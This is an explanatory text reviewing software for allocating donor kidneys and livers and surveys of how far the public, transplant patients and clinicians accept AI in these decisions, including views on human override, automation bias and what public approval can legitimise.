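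The software could also refer the case to a person. The organ deteriorates during the delay, so the software has to refer the right cases. The fine-tuned models would have been poor at this, because they rarely chose to flip a coin in the same cases as people did.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* describes software for a different decision, whether to offer a donor kidney in the normal order or out of order. The software is designed to leave the decision to people unless it has enough evidence under explicit rules. These rules resolved most cases in a test on records of 21,574 kidneys. The researchers' evaluation included the burden on staff as well as the consequences of bad decisions.

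They did use a language model, but only to help check the rules. They asked an agent based on GPT-6 to find 10 to 20 medical papers relevant to 113 of the rules, and to prioritize rules that might lead to a kidney being allocated out of sequence because of a high creatinine level. A high level can result from a sudden injury from which the donor's kidneys may recover. This task suits a language model better than choosing between patients does, because doctors can read the papers and decide for themselves whether to change the rule.

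## Surveys of what patients, the public and clinicians accept

Researchers have asked the public, patients and clinicians how much of a role they would give a machine in allocating organs or providing care. These surveys measure trust, but they can't establish whether a system is trustworthy. For example, American doctors relied on the race-adjusted kidney test for about two decades, although it meant that Black patients began accruing time on the transplant waiting list later.

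### A UK survey about livers

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) surveyed UK adults through Prolific, a research recruitment website. Of the 200 participants, 172 passed both attention checks. Participants read an explanation of AI, then answered most questions on seven-point scales.

| Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| AI in medicine is acceptable | 84.3% |
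| AI in liver allocation is acceptable | 69.2% |
| AI would be more consistent than people | 89% |
| AI would probably be less biased than people | 82.0% |
| AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of each case | 73.3% |
| AI would dehumanise healthcare | 61.6% |
| A transplant committee should be able to override the AI | 87.2% |

Given the overall percentages for each view, at least 31% of respondents must have both accepted AI in liver allocation and expected AI to dehumanise healthcare. People who feared dehumanisation were less accepting, and this fear predicted acceptance better than views on nuance or bias did. Expecting AI to be consistent made no significant difference, perhaps because nearly everyone expected it.

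The respondents also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. They gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability (whether people can understand how the decision-maker reaches a decision) and empathy. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues see this as implicit support for AI, which they think is likely to be more accurate than people. But patients who care mainly about accuracy still need someone to check it. The UK liver score underrated patients with cancer for years, and statisticians could correct it only because they could examine its predictions.

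The researchers randomly told some respondents that a transplant committee would decide and the rest that an AI would, then asked which facts about a patient should count. This made very little difference to the answers, so people apparently don't want a different rule just because a machine applies it. Most people wanted to count urgency, likely survival, years gained, age, and past and future drinking. Most thought crime, social disadvantage, gender and future contribution to society were irrelevant.

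Of the respondents, 40.7% preferred an AI that learns from earlier human decisions, 34.9% preferred one that people program with specific aims, and 24.4% were neutral.

The study was a pilot, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the sample is assumed to be random. But people who join online studies have internet access and spare time, and are probably more at ease with computers than many older people with liver disease. Only about 20 respondents did not identify as white, too few to show whether ethnic minorities share the majority's views. Respondents gave their first impressions of a complicated subject, before ChatGPT became widely popular.

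### The effect on willingness to donate

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also asked people whether they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were involved in allocating livers. Most (72.7%) disagreed, 16.8% were neutral and 10.5% agreed.

The 10.5% were 18 people. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 16%. But a small loss of donors could outweigh the gains from a better ranking. Suppose a service carries out 1,000 liver transplants a year and a new formula would save 30 more patients. If a tenth of its donors withdrew, there would be about 100 fewer transplants.

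The real loss would probably be smaller, because people who are less likely to donate might still do so, and some of the 18 may never have intended to donate. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues want further studies to check this. But the question was only about people's own organs, and relatives who distrust a ranking could refuse even if the dead person had no objection.

A better test would describe the same allocation rule to all participants, tell half that software applies it and half that a committee does, and then invite them to join the donor register. Researchers could then compare how many in each group registered, as well as what they said. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) still list the effect on donation among the ethical problems that need attention.

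### Kidney exchange and familiarity

An earlier survey, *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018), found people less sure about kidneys. It gave 296 online volunteers 18 decisions that either a computer or a person could make, including which patients to select for a round of kidney exchange. On a scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans", the average answer for kidneys was near the midpoint, which meant "not sure". People tended to favour computers for decisions they had already heard of computers making.

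To test whether familiarity changes opinions, the researchers asked 177 other people about kidney exchange before and after they read a short article on it. Their answers shifted towards favouring computers by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the combined results, this shift occurred even when the article didn't mention that computers might do the job better or that some exchanges already used them.

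Everyone read some version of the article, so there was no control group to show how far opinions would have moved without it. Answers about the other situations changed by about 0.2 points or less, which suggests that answers didn't simply drift when people were asked twice. Participants may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

If a few paragraphs can move opinion this far, many people probably had no firm view before reading them. A transplant service could therefore raise approval with a leaflet, without fixing any faults in how it ranks patients.

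### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), found much stronger resistance. In the first of their nine studies, 242 people in the US and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Some read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and others that an autonomous computer program would. They rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

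Other studies in the series found the same aversion to machines making parole, medical and military decisions. The aversion persisted when people knew the decision had turned out well, so they did not object only because they expected machines to make mistakes.

Bigman and Gray propose that people think moral decisions require a complete mind, with both *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, and *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. People generally credit machines with some agency and almost no experience. In their statistical analysis, this perceived lack of mind explained part of people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. Ordinary people thus seem to share some philosophers' worry that a machine can't act for moral reasons.

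The evidence that people dislike machines making these decisions is stronger than the evidence that they do so because machines seem mindless. People who already dislike the idea may call the machine mindless to justify their dislike. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, the aversion did not shrink, although it should have if the lack of feeling were a main cause. Making the machine seem more expert did reduce the aversion, but only when its advantage over people was especially obvious. Restricting the machine to giving advice also reduced it.

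Other research supports the general finding but suggests another cause. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues report that studies have repeatedly found people prefer a human to a computer for medical or ethical decisions, other things being equal. They also describe work by Longoni and colleagues on "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine treats patients as numbers and misses what is particular about each one. Explaining how an AI takes account of individual factors seemed to reduce people's aversion to it. Uniqueness neglect fits the UK survey well, since 73.3% expected AI to pay less attention to nuance.

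### Transplant patients and clinicians

People with direct experience of transplantation seem fairly open to AI. Liaigre, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 218 organ recipients and 92 professionals in France for *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*. Both groups most wanted AI to be used for matching donors with recipients, which was chosen by 58.1% of the patients who answered and 40.8% of the professionals. Opinions of AI were mildly positive, at 5.8 out of 10 for patients and 6.2 for professionals. The professionals' most common fear was that they would "forget to think", and both groups mentioned errors and dehumanised care as risks.

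This is weak support for letting a machine decide who gets an organ. Patients rated their knowledge of AI in transplantation at 0.5 out of 10, and only 20 had heard of its use there. "Matching" can also mean predicting whether an organ will suit a patient, without choosing between patients. The patients' answers about their perceptions were also not very consistent with one another, scoring 0.46 on a standard measure where researchers usually want at least 0.7.

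Every patient in the survey had already received an organ, on average about nine years earlier. Patients still waiting might feel differently about the ranking, and those who died waiting could not be surveyed.

*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports 36 interviews in Germany with kidney recipients and the people who support them. The interviewees thought AI could be useful for warning doctors of infection or rejection, but they wanted physicians to make the final decisions. Twenty-eight worried that AI might make care less personal. These interviews were about care after a transplant, where good advice for one patient doesn't disadvantage another. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about allocating kidneys, and most of them also wanted substantial human oversight.

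Strauss and colleagues interviewed clinicians at US transplant centres for a 2023 study. According to Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, the clinicians were "cautiously optimistic" about AI but had concerns about fairness, transparency and whether its decisions could be explained. Some thought its lack of emotion might help. The study's title refers to evaluating patients for a transplant, which comes before ranking them, so the clinicians may have been thinking of a somewhat different decision.

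Clinicians' public statements in 2026 mostly support AI as an assistant. Kourounis and colleagues say that it should augment human expertise, not replace it. They warn of *automation bias*, in which clinicians defer to a computer even when their own judgment is better. The risk is greater when clinicians are inexperienced or short of time. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) reports that several speakers at a meeting in Toronto stressed clinician oversight. In November, the physician Arthur Lazarus argued in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide* that allocation must stay accountable to people.

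Clinicians know more about transplantation than online volunteers do, but they also have an interest in keeping the decisions for themselves. The word "assist" is also vague, because it could mean software that adds up points under a published rule or a language model whose ranking a tired doctor approves.

### Older people and a medicine robot

There is less evidence on care robots. *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly*, by Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps, describes a 2017 online survey about an imaginary robot that brings people their medicine. The robot would keep a list of each patient's values, such as privacy and independence, and consider the most important ones first. The 102 respondents read two scenarios and saw how reordering the values changed what the robot did.

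The older group, which seems to mean people over 50, had only 12 respondents. Four of them (33%) said they would trust the robot inherently, without needing to understand how it makes decisions, compared with 16% of younger respondents. At the younger group's rate, about two of the 12 would have said this, so the difference is about two people.

Ten of the 12 also wanted to be able to change how the robot made decisions, and the other two were undecided. Poulsen and his co-authors see a contradiction between trusting a robot inherently and wanting to control it. They suggest that some older people may be so desperate for care that they will accept whatever is available. Twelve answers are too few to establish that. There may also be no contradiction, since a passenger can trust a taxi driver and still want to choose the destination.

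Their concern about the trust itself is more convincing. The robot did not exist, and the respondents knew that its main features were mostly untested. A company could exploit this readiness to trust by selling a poor product. The survey also doesn't show how Irene and Samuel would feel about a robot that had to decide which of them to help first, because the imaginary robot only adapted its care to one person's values.

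### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether researchers offer a human alternative. Bigman and Gray compared machines with people. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues deliberately asked about AI alone, and they accept that this may have produced more positive answers. If everyone rated a committee 6 out of 7 and software 5, they would all find the software acceptable but still prefer the committee. Even the program in Bigman and Gray's driving study scored 2.80, only slightly below the midpoint of 3.

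Acceptance may also depend on whether the machine advises or decides, but the evidence is mixed. Bigman and Gray found that people were more accepting of a machine that advised, and 87.2% of the UK respondents wanted a committee to be able to override the AI. Yet Kramer and colleagues told some volunteers that people could override the computer and others that nobody could, and found no significant difference in three rounds of the survey. Perhaps people endorse an override when asked about it directly, but otherwise give it little thought.

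The UK survey question also left out the drawbacks of an override. A respondent might want strict limits on overrides after learning how often American procurement staff have skipped patients on the list, or easier overrides after learning that UK liver patients had no way to appeal.

Clinicians seem to trust AI less when the stakes are higher. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in acute care. Three-quarters trusted AI at least somewhat for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care. Critically ill patients can change quickly, so clinicians may reasonably expect predictions about them to be less reliable, and their lower trust need not be prejudice against machines.

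In the same survey, 79% of clinicians said that understanding an AI's outputs increased their trust. That could be a problem, because Kourounis and colleagues cite evidence that explanations sometimes make clinicians more confident in an AI that is wrong.

The answers also depend on who responds and what they know. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) reports a survey of 313 patients in an American safety-net health system, which serves many people with little money or insurance. Although 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, only 40% had heard that it could predict the risk of illness or death. Only 5% of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

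Research on health services in general is consistent with the transplant interviews. Kourounis and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Health Foundation, a British charity, as evidence that patients accept AI for letters and scheduling but want it to support rather than make decisions about diagnosis and treatment. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* (2026) reports that published evidence on patients' attitudes to AI in high-stakes decisions is limited and that these attitudes vary with context. None of these studies surveyed a representative national sample about a specific rule for ranking organ recipients.

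### Public approval and legitimacy

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that public support, if larger studies confirm it, would give democratic legitimacy to using AI in liver allocation, but they do not conclude that services should use it. Public support should carry some weight in that decision, and a service that imposed a method most people rejected would risk losing donors.

But people can accept the use of AI in liver allocation without endorsing a particular rule. The 69.2% who found it acceptable did not choose between counting five years of survival and counting twenty, so their approval can't settle whether Leila or Martin should get the liver.

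People may also approve of a system because they misunderstand how it works. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that the public may know more about human prejudice than about statistical bias, and they warn against giving the public's views too much moral weight. If a tenant supports a ranking program because she expects it to be unbiased, and doesn't know that it deducts points from tenants, her support doesn't justify the deduction.

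High approval can't replace any of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair procedure. But a committee can use surveys to learn which reasons the public considers relevant and which of its decisions need explaining. For example, most of the UK respondents would give some priority to patients who drank less in the past, though they may have been thinking either of how likely the transplant was to succeed or of how much patients were to blame for their illness.

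Public disapproval is not decisive either, because the right response depends on the reason for it. A service can answer people who object that software has no feelings by explaining that a committee chose the rule and the software only adds up the points. But if people object because nobody can correct a mistake, the service should create an appeals process instead of trying to explain the software better.

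A more useful survey would show people the actual rule, including what it predicts and which patients would move down the list. It would include patients still waiting, give everyone time to discuss the rule, and compare it with a realistic alternative. Approval in such a survey would be much better evidence that people accept the rule, though an auditor would still have to check that the software follows it.
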